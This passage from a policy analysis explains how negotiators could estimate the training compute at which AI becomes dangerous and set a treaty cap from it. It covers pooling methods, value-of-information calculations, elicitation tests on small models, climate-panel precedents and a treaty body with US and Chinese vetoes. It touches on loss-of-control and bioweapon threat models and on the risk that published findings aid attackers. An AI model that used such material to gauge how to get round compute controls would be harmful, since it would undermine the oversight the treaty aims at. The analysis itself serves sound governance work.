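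The most serious weakness is that nobody will ever observe C*. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP turns out to be dangerous, then C* was at most 10^26, and an expert who thought that nearly impossible was wrong. But if the model is harmless, a better developer might still have made a dangerous one with the same compute. We can therefore discover that an estimate was too high, but hardly ever that it was too low. It may also become harder to tell whether a model has the capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

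### Bringing the sources to common units

Before combining estimates, an analyst has to express them all in physical FLOP, for the same capability and for methods from the same date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* and the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues both give the requirement in effective compute, but with different base years and for different capabilities.

The table converts some published medians to the methods of late 2026, assuming that training becomes three times as efficient each year.

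| Source | Capability | Median as stated | Date of methods | With methods of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | TAI | about 10^34.5 | 2020 | 10^31.6 |
| Barnett | TAI | 10^32 | 2023 | 10^30.3 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 10^27.3 | August 2026 | 10^27.2 |
| Metaculus | Economic growth above 30% | 10^30.7 | Unknown future year | Needs a date first |

Cotra's and Kokotajlo's estimates differ by seven orders of magnitude. Nearly three of those disappear when both estimates assume methods from the same date. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because one estimate is for AI that transforms the economy and the other is for AI that replaces programmers. Averaging the figures without adjusting for this difference would produce a number that describes neither outcome.

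A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* objected that Barnett had used assumptions suited to an upper bound and then treated the result as an overall estimate. An analyst can easily make the same mistake when pooling estimates. The analyst should use an upper bound to rule out curves that stretch too far upwards, but not to lower the probability at small run sizes.

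### Two ways to pool

Once the sources are comparable, there are two standard ways to combine their densities f₁, f₂ and so on, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. The linear pool is a weighted average:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x).

The logarithmic pool is a weighted product, divided by a constant Z so that the total probability is 1:

f(x) = (1/Z) Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ.

As an illustration, suppose one normal curve over the exponent of C* has a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst might get similar curves by converting a biological or scaling-law estimate into the first and a trend forecast into the second. With equal weights, the linear pool has a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 3. The logarithmic pool is also normal, with a mean of 27.4 and a standard deviation of 1.34.

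| Chance that C* is below | Wide curve | Narrow curve | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4.8% | 15.9% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| 10^25 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 10^24 | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| 10^23 | 0.38% | 0.003% | 0.19% | 0.05% |

The logarithmic pool gives a higher risk than the other method at 10^25 FLOP, but at 10^23 its estimate is lower by a factor of almost four. The two estimates happen to be equal at about 10^24, the limit MIRI proposes.

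In the row for 10^25, the logarithmic pool gives 3.7% even though both sources give 2.3%. This is because multiplying the densities removes nearly all the probability above 10^31 FLOP, where the wide curve has half its weight and the narrow curve has almost none. Rescaling then spreads that probability over the region where both curves have some, mostly between 10^25 and 10^30, whereas the linear pool leaves it above 10^31.

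At lower values of C*, the narrow curve's probabilities are so close to zero that multiplying by them brings the result close to zero too. For example, the narrow curve gives C* only a 0.003% chance of lying below 10^23 FLOP, while the wide curve gives 0.38%. The linear pool includes half of the wide curve's figure, or 0.19 percentage points, however small the narrow curve's figure is.

The linear pool also preserves disagreement between the sources. Its variance is the average variance within the sources (here 5) plus the variance between their means (here 4). Murphy and colleagues found a similar split in the FRI panel, where experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation. If that were also true of C*, a typical expert's standard deviation would be about 70% of the whole panel's, so a negotiator who relied on a single adviser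 would get a distribution that was too narrow.

The linear pool makes sense when the sources are rival accounts and one of them is roughly right, which was also Cotra's reason for mixing her anchors. It tends to be too wide when every source is already well calibrated. The logarithmic pool is useful when new evidence arrives, because updating each source and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and updating once. In a linear pool, the weights have to change too.

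For a cap, the veto is the logarithmic pool's main drawback, because the narrow curve's 0.003% comes only from its formula. If the analyst gives the narrow curve the same 10% allowance for error as in the earlier mixture, spread evenly over exponents from 22 to 32, the chance that C* lies below 10^23 FLOP becomes 0.7% in the linear pool and 0.8% in the logarithmic pool. The two results are now close, and both are several times higher than before. Analysts should therefore correct the tails of each source before choosing a pooling rule.

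Many surveys take the median answer, which is simpler. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) combined its experts' distributions this way. With two sources, taking the median of each quantile is the same as averaging the quantiles, which here gives a normal curve with a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 2. This curve puts 0.13% below 10^23 FLOP, between the figures from the two original pools. In a larger group, the median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. That protects the result from careless answers, but it also discards the answer of a lone expert who has noticed a way to build a dangerous model with little compute.

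### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling can make a distribution too narrow if the sources share evidence. Suppose three experts all adopt the same model's curve for log10 C*, with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 3. An analyst who treats their answers as independent measurements and averages them by precision gets a standard deviation of 1.73. Without any new evidence, the chance that C* lies below 10^25 FLOP drops from 2.3% to 0.03%.

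Equal-weight linear pooling avoids the false precision but still gives the copied curve too much influence. If three of the four sources are copies of that curve and the fourth is the narrow trend-based curve, the copies get 75% of the weight.

Models also share assumptions. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its assumed training requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, and the range of 10^33 to 10^41, from Cotra's report. Pooling GATE's estimate with Cotra's distribution would count the biological anchors twice.

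Agreement between sources can also be partly luck. Convergence Analysis, a research group, found it notable that Epoch AI's model and Cotra's gave median dates only two decades apart despite their different methods. But Epoch AI had estimated two of its model's inputs by judgement, and when Convergence Analysis varied them within a range the group considered plausible, the forecasts changed completely.

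The best remedy is to weight lines of evidence instead of people. Organisers can ask each expert which models they relied on and what their estimate would be without them. Experts whose answers rest on the same model then share one weight, and the others keep their own. People can't fully forget what they have read, so some double counting will remain, and the pooled curve should be somewhat wider than the calculated one.

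### Choosing the weights

Calibration questions can show how much weight to give each expert, but no comparable test exists for a model that makes a single prediction about C*, so someone has to judge how much to trust it. Epoch AI published such judgments in its 2023 review of timeline models, where its staff rated how convincing they found each one. They rated Cotra's highest among models built on the mechanics of AI progress, and Davidson's highest among models that relied on broader historical patterns.

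The precedent is useful mainly because readers can see the ratings and substitute their own. It also shows that such weights can become outdated quickly, since Cotra's dates began to look too late within a few years. A negotiator's analysts should expect to revise their own weights whenever a testable part of a model, such as its assumed rate of efficiency gains, turns out to be wrong.

How much the weights matter depends on the run size. In the example with the original normal curves, raising the wide curve's weight from 20% to 80% leaves the linear pool at 2.3% for 10^25 FLOP and moves the logarithmic pool from 2.8% to 4.1%. For 10^23 FLOP, the same change raises the linear pool from 0.08% to 0.31% and the logarithmic pool from 0.01% to 0.25%. Two analysts who trust different models could therefore give fairly similar probabilities that 10^25 FLOP is enough, but probabilities that differ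 by a factor of up to 25 for 10^23 FLOP.

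## What the width implies for the cap, and what narrowing it is worth

A negotiator with a pooled distribution for danger-onset compute (C*) still has to turn it into one number. The simplest way is to choose a tolerated probability, a, and set the cap at the run size with exactly that chance of being enough. If log10 C* follows a normal curve with median m and standard deviation σ, the rule is

log10(cap) = m − z × σ,

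where z depends only on a. It is 1.64 for a tolerance of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. With a median of 10^28 FLOP, the rule gives these caps:

| Tolerated probability | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10^27.7 | 10^27.5 | 10^27.2 |
| 5% | 10^26.4 | 10^24.7 | 10^23.1 |
| 1% | 10^25.7 | 10^23.3 | 10^21.0 |
| 0.1% | 10^24.9 | 10^21.8 | 10^18.7 |

At a 1% tolerance, raising the median by one order of magnitude raises the cap by one order of magnitude, while raising the standard deviation by the same amount lowers the cap by 2.33 orders. That multiplier, z, depends on the tolerance. It is above 1 for any tolerance below about 16%, and in that range a change in the standard deviation moves the cap more than an equal change in the median. At a 40% tolerance, the standard deviation makes little difference.

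### How much risk to tolerate

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have published how much risk they tolerate. The AI Futures Project cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A footnote in *new ai safety treaty paper out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the US nuclear regulator's goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. The AI Futures Project's example for AI is far looser, at 1% existential risk per company per month. Over 18 months and three companies, the total risk is about 40%, which the group calls enormously high.

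None of these figures can be used directly in the quantile rule. Rates per hour or per year suit events that have a new chance of happening in each period, but whether 10^24 FLOP is enough to make AI dangerous with today's methods is a single fact that applies to every run. If it isn't enough, more runs of that size add no risk.

In the rule, a is also the chance that somebody could train a dangerous model under the cap, which is higher than the chance of a disaster. If such a model would lead to disaster with probability r, a tolerated disaster risk of t gives a = t / r. Over a 20-year treaty, the nuclear goal adds up to a t of 0.2%. If r is 10%, then a is 2%, and the cap is 10^25.9 FLOP if the standard deviation is 1 and 10^21.8 FLOP if it is 3.

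### The beliefs behind proposed caps

The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much risk a supporter of a proposed cap accepts under a given distribution. The table uses two distributions. The wide one has a median of 10^32 FLOP and a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, like Barnett's for transformative AI. The narrow one, which someone who trusts measured trends might hold, has a median of 10^27.5 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude.

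| Cap | Proposed by | Chance it is enough, wide curve | Chance it is enough, narrow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; Miotti, Bilge and colleagues | 5% | 31% |

The two medians differ by a factor of about 30,000, but people who hold these views could agree on a cap of 10^25 FLOP. With a 1% tolerance, both would choose a cap between 10^25.0 and 10^25.2. They would disagree sharply about a cap of 10^27, which is hard to defend on the narrow curve.

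The curves cross at about 10^25.25 FLOP, where each gives a 1.2% chance of danger. Below that point, the wide curve gives the higher chance, even though the person who holds it expects danger to need far more compute. If the tolerated chance is 0.1%, the wide curve implies a cap of 10^22.7 FLOP and the narrow one implies a cap of 10^24.4 FLOP.

These beliefs would justify the caps. The proposers may not hold them, and they did not all have the same danger in mind.

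### What the rule leaves out

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that compute thresholds can catch large but benign models. The quantile rule doesn't account for what is lost by banning them.

*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap in chemical regulation. Its "target-risk" decision-maker acts when the risk is clearly above a set level, whatever the controls cost. Its "benefit-risk" decision-maker adds the cost of controls to the cost of harm and looks for the option with the lowest total.

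To extend the earlier comparison of two caps to every possible level, let v be the value of raising the limit by one order of magnitude, D the cost of a disaster, and f(x) the probability per order of magnitude at exponent x. If every dangerous model leads to disaster, a benefit-risk negotiator raises the cap until

f(x) = v / D.

Suppose v is 1% of D and the median is again 10^28 FLOP. The best cap is then 10^25.3 FLOP if the standard deviation is 1 and 10^21.2 FLOP if it is 3. The chance that the cap is too high is 0.3% in the first case and 1.1% in the second. Someone with a wide curve should tolerate more risk because lowering the cap by another order of magnitude reduces that risk by less.

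The value of a higher cap also changes over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the near-term figure may be too high. But if the projected growth is roughly right, a cap of 10^26 would block a few projects at first and hundreds later. Pressure to raise the cap would then grow while better methods made the cap less safe.

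As methods improve, someone needs the authority to recalculate the quantile and change the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can change the EU's FLOP thresholds without a full parliamentary vote.

The rule also sets the cap from the lower tail of the curve, where there is the least evidence, and it can produce a cap that inspectors couldn't enforce. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, one H100 would reach 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips might remain unaccounted for even after investigators traced most owners. With a standard deviation of 3, negotiators would have to accept more risk, rely on other controls or find evidence that narrows the curve.

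### What information is worth

Decision theorists value evidence by how much it improves a decision. The expected value of perfect information is the expected loss from the best choice today minus the expected loss if the decision-maker could learn the truth before choosing. The expected value of imperfect information is the same difference when the decision-maker instead learns the result of a study that may be wrong. By this measure, a study has no value if none of its possible results would change the decision.

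Suppose there is a 20% chance that C* is low enough for a loose cap to be dangerous. A strict cap loses 1 unit of benefits. A loose cap loses 20 units if C* is that low and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, and negotiators should choose the strict cap. If they could first learn whether C* is that low, they would need the strict cap only a fifth of the time, which would reduce their expected loss from 1 unit to 0.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.8 units.

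Now suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether C* is low or not. After a reassuring result, the chance that C* is low is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 5.9%.

A loose cap would still have an expected loss of 20 × 0.059, or about 1.18, so negotiators should keep the strict one. The study is worth nothing because it can't change their decision.

If the study is right 90% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the chance to 2.7%. Loosening the cap then has an expected loss of 0.54, compared with 1 for keeping it, so negotiators should loosen it. They get a reassuring result 74% of the time, so the total expected loss is 0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 0.54 = 0.66. The study is therefore worth 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. The break-even accuracy is about 83%.

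Overall accuracy can mislead, because a false alarm costs 1 and false reassurance costs 20:

| Study | Right overall | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.8 |
| Right 90% of the time in both cases | 90% | 0.34 |
| Right 80% of the time in both cases | 80% | 0 |
| Never misses a low C*, but gives a false alarm in 40% of safe cases | 68% | 0.48 |
| Never gives a false alarm, but misses 30% of low cases | 94% | 0 |

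A study's value also depends on what negotiators believed beforehand. If they thought there was only a 3% chance that C* was low, they would start with the loose cap, with an expected loss of 0.6. The study that is right 80% of the time would then be worth 0.26, because it could persuade them to tighten the cap.

A study is worth less the longer it takes. In their examples of chemical testing, Hagiwara and colleagues found that speed strongly affected a test's value, even when a faster test reduced uncertainty by less. Suppose the costs in the worked case fall evenly over ten years and the study with 90% accuracy takes three. If the strict cap applies in the meantime, the study's worth drops from 0.34 to 0.24. If the loose cap applies instead, the expected cost of those three years is 1.2 rather than 0.3. The extra 0.9 is more than the 0.56 that perfect information could save in the remaining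 seven years. In this example, negotiators should fund the research but impose the strict cap first.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates the value of evidence in a related problem. In its economic model, a regulator limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development, without knowing how productive safety research is. A policy designed to work even if productivity is low gives up 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that productivity matched the model's central assumption, the loss could be as low as 4.1%. The figures come from one scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, but they show how evidence can reduce the economic loss from a safety guarantee.

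### Which studies could change a cap

A study that measured log10 C* with a standard error of 1 would reduce the standard deviation of our estimate from 2 to about 0.9. With a median of 10^28 and a 1% tolerance, the cap would rise from 10^23.3 to an average of 10^25.9 FLOP. In about one case in thirteen, the measured C* would be low enough that the cap would fall instead. No available study measures C* that directly, but several could reduce one source of error.

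They can be compared using the trend forecast for a working year of software tasks, which has a median of 10^29.4 FLOP. The table adds a factor-of-three uncertainty about the starting model's training compute to the errors in the original calculation.

| Improvement | σ | Cap at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Better elicitation removes the error in the starting model's ability | 1.18 | 5 × 10^26 |
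| Disclosure removes the error in its training compute | 1.12 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Uplift trials halve the error in the danger level | 1.04 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Controlled training halves the error in the slope | 1.01 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| All four | 0.54 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

These gains disappear if the analyst keeps the earlier 10% allowance for a mistaken argument, spread evenly over exponents from 22 to 32. The cap at a 1% tolerance is then 10^23 FLOP with or without the improvements in the table, because almost all the probability at that level comes from the allowance. Halving the allowance to 5% would raise the cap to 10^24. A negotiator with a strict tolerance would therefore benefit most from a study that tests whether small training runs can be dangerous.

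The most direct test is elicitation on existing models. A skilled team would take models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP and try to get the dangerous capability out of them with fine-tuning, tools and ample inference compute. If the team succeeded with a model, C* could be no higher than that model's training compute, and the cap would have to come down. If the team failed, that would be evidence that C* is above 10^24. Suppose the team would succeed 80% of the time if C* were below 10^24. After a failed attempt, the cap in the example with a 10% allowance would rise from 10^23 to about 10^24.6 FLOP, nearly a fortyfold increase. If the team would succeed only half the time, the cap would rise to about 10^24.

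The lower success rate may be more realistic, since nobody trained these models to be as dangerous as possible. Testers also need large token budgets to avoid false reassurance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots the fewest tokens any agent needed on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks against the time the task takes a person. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out first on the longest ones.

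Researchers could run a controlled experiment by training a series of models with the same methods at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, then measuring the same dangerous skill in each. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for the largest run, the series would cost about $1.1 million in compute. The results would show how steeply the skill rises and whether it jumps, which would test both the slope of the trend forecast and the assumption behind it. All four models would use less training compute than many that people can already download, so the experiment would add little danger. It can't show whether the trend continues above 10^24 FLOP.

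**Compute disclosure.** Disclosure would move the cap by less than a factor of two in the table, but it takes almost no effort and could happen within weeks. Epoch AI had training-compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute and that outside evaluators based at each company monitor the figures. That would help, but analysts estimating C* also need to know how many FLOP were used to train each model.

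Disclosure can also test a treaty's assumptions. *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, assumed that companies could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. After Anthropic's December disclosure, backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to do so, if they aren't already.

Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, provide the best evidence on what level of help is dangerous, but they are slow and need many participants. In the 153-person biology trial, about 6% of people finished the core tasks. A trial would need roughly 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 1,400 to compare three models of different sizes with a control group. By the time the results arrived, developers would have better models. A large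 positive result could still justify lowering the cap, but a null result from a small trial shouldn't justify raising it.

On this evidence, elicitation from small models should come first, then controlled training below the cap. Companies should disclose their compute in any case, since there is little reason to wait.

### The hazard of learning by training larger models

The most informative experiment would be to train a model at the proposed loose cap and see whether it is dangerous. In the worked case, the model would have a 20% chance of being dangerous. If containment of a dangerous model failed with probability r, the expected loss would be 0.2 × r × 20 = 4r. Perfect information is worth 0.8, so even an experiment that provided it would be worth running only if r were below 20%. If the results were right 90% of the time, r would have to be below 8.5%.

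*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing (scaling a technology up), which may be irreversible, from learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or wants. This limit restricts how far the technology can scale in each period and changes with new evidence. An earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), supports a tax on research up to a hard quota, which can also adapt to what the regulator learns.

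For a treaty, this suggests raising a low cap in small steps, though these are safer only if people learn enough between them to stop in time. The danger of training a stronger, unfamiliar model, which Gan calls "step hazard", depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. Suppose C* has a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, and runs of 10^24 FLOP have proved safe. Moving to 10^25 then carries a 4.5% chance of reaching C*. Two steps of half an order of magnitude carry chances of 1.8% and 2.8%, which combine to the same 4.5%. Stopping after a warning at the halfway point would avoid the second risk, but there may be no warning if dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

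Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that harm grows smoothly with scale, which fits gradual social damage better than a sudden loss of control. Their result is a good argument for revising a cap as evidence arrives, but it doesn't show that any particular increase is safe.

### Uncertainty and cooperation

Narrowing the distribution might also make countries more willing to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each group had to buy enough chips to avoid a catastrophe that would cost every player €15. The expensive chips cost €1 each and returned €0.05 to every player, so a selfish player lost €0.95 on each one. In theory, cooperation could last only if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than

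15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

The results matched the theory closely. When players knew the threshold was 150, eight groups out of ten avoided catastrophe. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

Partial narrowing may therefore achieve little. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes their earlier experiment, in which cutting the uncertainty by 70% had no effect on cooperation, while cutting it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* reports the team's estimate that uncertainty has to shrink to within about 10% of the true threshold. For C*, that is 0.04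 orders of magnitude, and none of the studies above would narrow the uncertainty nearly that much.

A warning that danger is nearer than expected may not be enough either. In the newer experiment, with 750 people, groups learned halfway through that the threshold had become harder to avoid. They contributed more, but not significantly more than groups that had faced a similarly demanding but very uncertain threshold from the start. Governments could face the same problem if better methods lower C* while a treaty is in force.

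The climate game is an imperfect comparison for a compute cap because its players' contributions add up, whereas a single training run could cause an AI disaster. A treaty capping compute also replaces the unknown threshold with a definite limit that inspectors can check. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it won't restrain countries, so a treaty needs penalties such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

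## Who could produce an estimate that rival states accept

Penalties for breaking a cap matter only if governments have accepted the cap, and their acceptance depends partly on whether they trust the estimate of danger-onset compute (C*) behind it. Suppose American and Chinese analysts both give C* a median of 10^28 FLOP, but the Americans use a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the Chinese use two. If the cap is set so that there is a 1% chance C* lies below it, the Chinese estimate gives a cap about 200 times lower. Both estimates are defensible, and neither government can tell whether the other's analysts chose theirs honestly.

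Each side has reason to be suspicious of the other's estimate. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. A high cap would let the US keep using that advantage in training. At 10^24 FLOP, where a run costs about a million dollars, the advantage would matter much less, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty would give up the American lead. A trailing country gains from a low cap, or from any cap that stops the leader from advancing while others catch up. A dangerous model would threaten both countries, so neither wants a cap that is badly wrong, but each might welcome an error in its own favour.

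A government might also reject an estimate because it couldn't enforce the resulting cap. Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute threshold at which an enforcement policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Their analysis takes the threshold as given, so someone else has to supply it.

### The bodies that exist

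The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a regular scientific review. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members, including two from the US and two from China, serve in a personal capacity. They document scientific consensus and disagreement but do not recommend policy. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a UN press release (2026).

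The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. It could therefore estimate C* for AI that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but not for AI that helps a government's weapons programme. The panel considers even the terrorist risk "poorly understood".

National AI institutes also formed a network in 2024, which began with ten members and has run joint tests of models. Some members, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can do the experiments needed to estimate C*, unlike the two report-writing bodies. But China was not a founding member, and a test won't settle a dispute between two sides if only one of them helped run it.

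None of these bodies appears to have stated how much training compute is dangerous, or the probability that a given amount is. The UN panel's list of gaps in the evidence doesn't include this question either. But its members say they are ready to take on new tasks from governments, and they can publish short briefs between annual reports, so governments could ask the panel for an estimate.

### How climate scientists agreed on an uncertain number

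Governments have accepted a shared estimate of an uncertain quantity before, for climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave the same range in 2013 but no best estimate, because its lines of evidence disagreed. In 2021 it gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C.

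The range narrowed because scientists combined separate lines of evidence, including the physics of the atmosphere, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. The physics gives a formula:

warming = extra energy trapped by the doubling / extra energy lost to space per degree.

The IPCC's central values, in watts per square metre, give 3.9 / 1.16, or about 3.4°C. The denominator could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8, and that uncertainty alone allows anything from 2.2°C to nearly 8°C. Evidence from ice ages and ancient warm periods makes the highest values hard to believe. This evidence has different weaknesses from the physics, so the two together support a narrower range than either does alone.

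The IPCC also defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%, so governments reading the same sentence have the same number in mind. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, which means oil exporters and low-lying island states have to agree on the wording even though they want opposite conclusions. The IPCC does not decide how much warming is acceptable, and a panel on C* could likewise leave negotiators to decide how much risk to tolerate.

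Such a panel could assess tests of existing models, controlled training experiments and trend forecasts separately before combining them. It would need to give lower-tail probabilities in numbers as well as words, because the IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, reducing the tolerated risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the cap by 1.5 orders of magnitude, but both risks would be called "exceptionally unlikely".

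The comparison is limited because no physical law connects FLOP to danger, so a panel would have nothing like the energy formula to organise the evidence. The uncertainty is also far greater. The IPCC's very likely range spans a factor of 2.5, while a 90% range for C* with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude spans a factor of about four million.

C* also falls as training becomes more efficient. The IPCC could take eight years between its last two estimates because doubling carbon dioxide has much the same effect whenever it happens. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, C* falls about 6,600-fold in eight years. The UN panel's annual reports would limit the fall between estimates to about threefold, provided that its members don't have to negotiate every line with governments.

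Scientists control the text of both AI reports, so they can work faster and are harder to pressure. But governments that haven't approved a finding can more easily ignore it when it becomes inconvenient. A reasonable compromise would be for governments to approve the question and method in advance and leave the numbers to the scientists.

### A treaty body with two vetoes

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the FLOP thresholds. It would have much better evidence than any existing panel because it would monitor permitted training runs and evaluate the resulting models. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once.

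An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would appoint the Director-General, set the budget and oversee the body. The council would decide by consensus, so either member could veto a change the technical body proposes. Other countries could be invited to some discussions, but they would have no vote on a cap that would also bind them.

The Director-General could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Training methods usually improve by only about 9% in 30 days, so this power would be of little use against gradual progress, but it would be useful if someone discovered a much more efficient way to train.

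The vetoes protect both countries from an estimate they distrust, but they also let either country block a necessary reduction, and a fixed cap becomes less safe as training methods improve. Negotiators could fix this by having the cap fall on an agreed schedule, by perhaps a factor of three each year, unless both countries voted to stop it. The draft's limits on research might justify a slower schedule if evaluations showed that the limits were working.

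### Secret figures

Climate scientists share most of their data, but AI companies withhold their training compute figures, methods and many test results. The UN panel's members say that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

Companies could disclose their figures to a small group of inspectors instead of publishing them. Under the draft treaty, staff of the technical body could examine the code and data for new training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP at the training site, but could not take data away. A panel could use the same arrangement for past runs and publish only the fitted trend. With so few leading companies, though, a rival might still work out which company had contributed which figure.

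Joint experiments would require less trust, because each team could repeat any run whose result it doubted. American and Chinese teams could each run the controlled training experiment on the same series of small models and compare their results. This works only for methods that both sides are willing to share. The most efficient methods determine C*, and they are probably secret, so the experiments would give only an upper bound on C* for developers who have those methods.

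Publishing the answer could also help attackers. If a panel announced that 10^25 FLOP was enough to train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a hostile group would learn that the project was feasible and that the computing would cost roughly $10 million. The methods would help such a group far more than the number, so the panel could publish the probability and withhold the methods and the model. Outsiders then couldn't check the finding, and if experts cleared by both governments checked it, each government would learn from its own expert how to build the model. Reassuring results pose much less of a problem, because a failed attempt to make a small model dangerous reveals little.

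### A range with dissents

Members of a panel that has to agree on one number have a reason to exaggerate, and the best exaggeration depends on how the panel combines their answers. Suppose one country's experts give 10^24 FLOP a 0.1% chance of being enough to train a dangerous AI, and the other's give it 10%. A linear pool with equal weights gives about 5%, and would still give 5% if the less worried experts answered zero. A logarithmic pool of the same two answers gives about 1%. This method favors the less worried experts, who could lower the result to 0.03% by answering one in a million.

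Publishing the estimates separately removes most of this incentive. The UN panel is well suited to this because its mandate covers disagreements and no member has to endorse every point. The table shows what such a report might contain. The first two estimates are the wide and narrow curves used earlier to test the proposed caps. The dissenter accepts the narrow curve but adds the 10% allowance used earlier for a mistaken argument.

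| Run size (FLOP) | Wide curve | Narrow curve | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.4% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 10^25 | 1% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 10^27 | 5% | 31% | 33% |

Negotiators could see from this at which run sizes the two main groups agree, and that the dissent hardly matters at 10^27 but would rule out even a 10^24 run for someone who accepts at most a 1% risk. They couldn't see either of these things from a single pooled curve.

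One objection is that each government will quote whichever estimate suits it, and may find an expert to supply one. The panel could require dissenters to name a mechanism, give their evidence and find a co-signatory from another country. That would stop some dissents written to suit a government, but it might also silence a lone expert who was right.

It also matters whether the scientists report before or after negotiators set the tolerance. At a 5% tolerance, the wide curve gives a cap 16 times higher than the narrow one, but at 0.1% it gives a cap nearly 50 times lower. A government that wants a high cap therefore doesn't know which curve to favour until the tolerance is set. If the scientists report first, governments can still bargain over the tolerance, but they must do so openly instead of through their choice of experts.

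### The position in late 2026

As far as is known, no government or company has publicly asked for such an estimate. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the term that replaces "artificial intelligence" under an order of the same day (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

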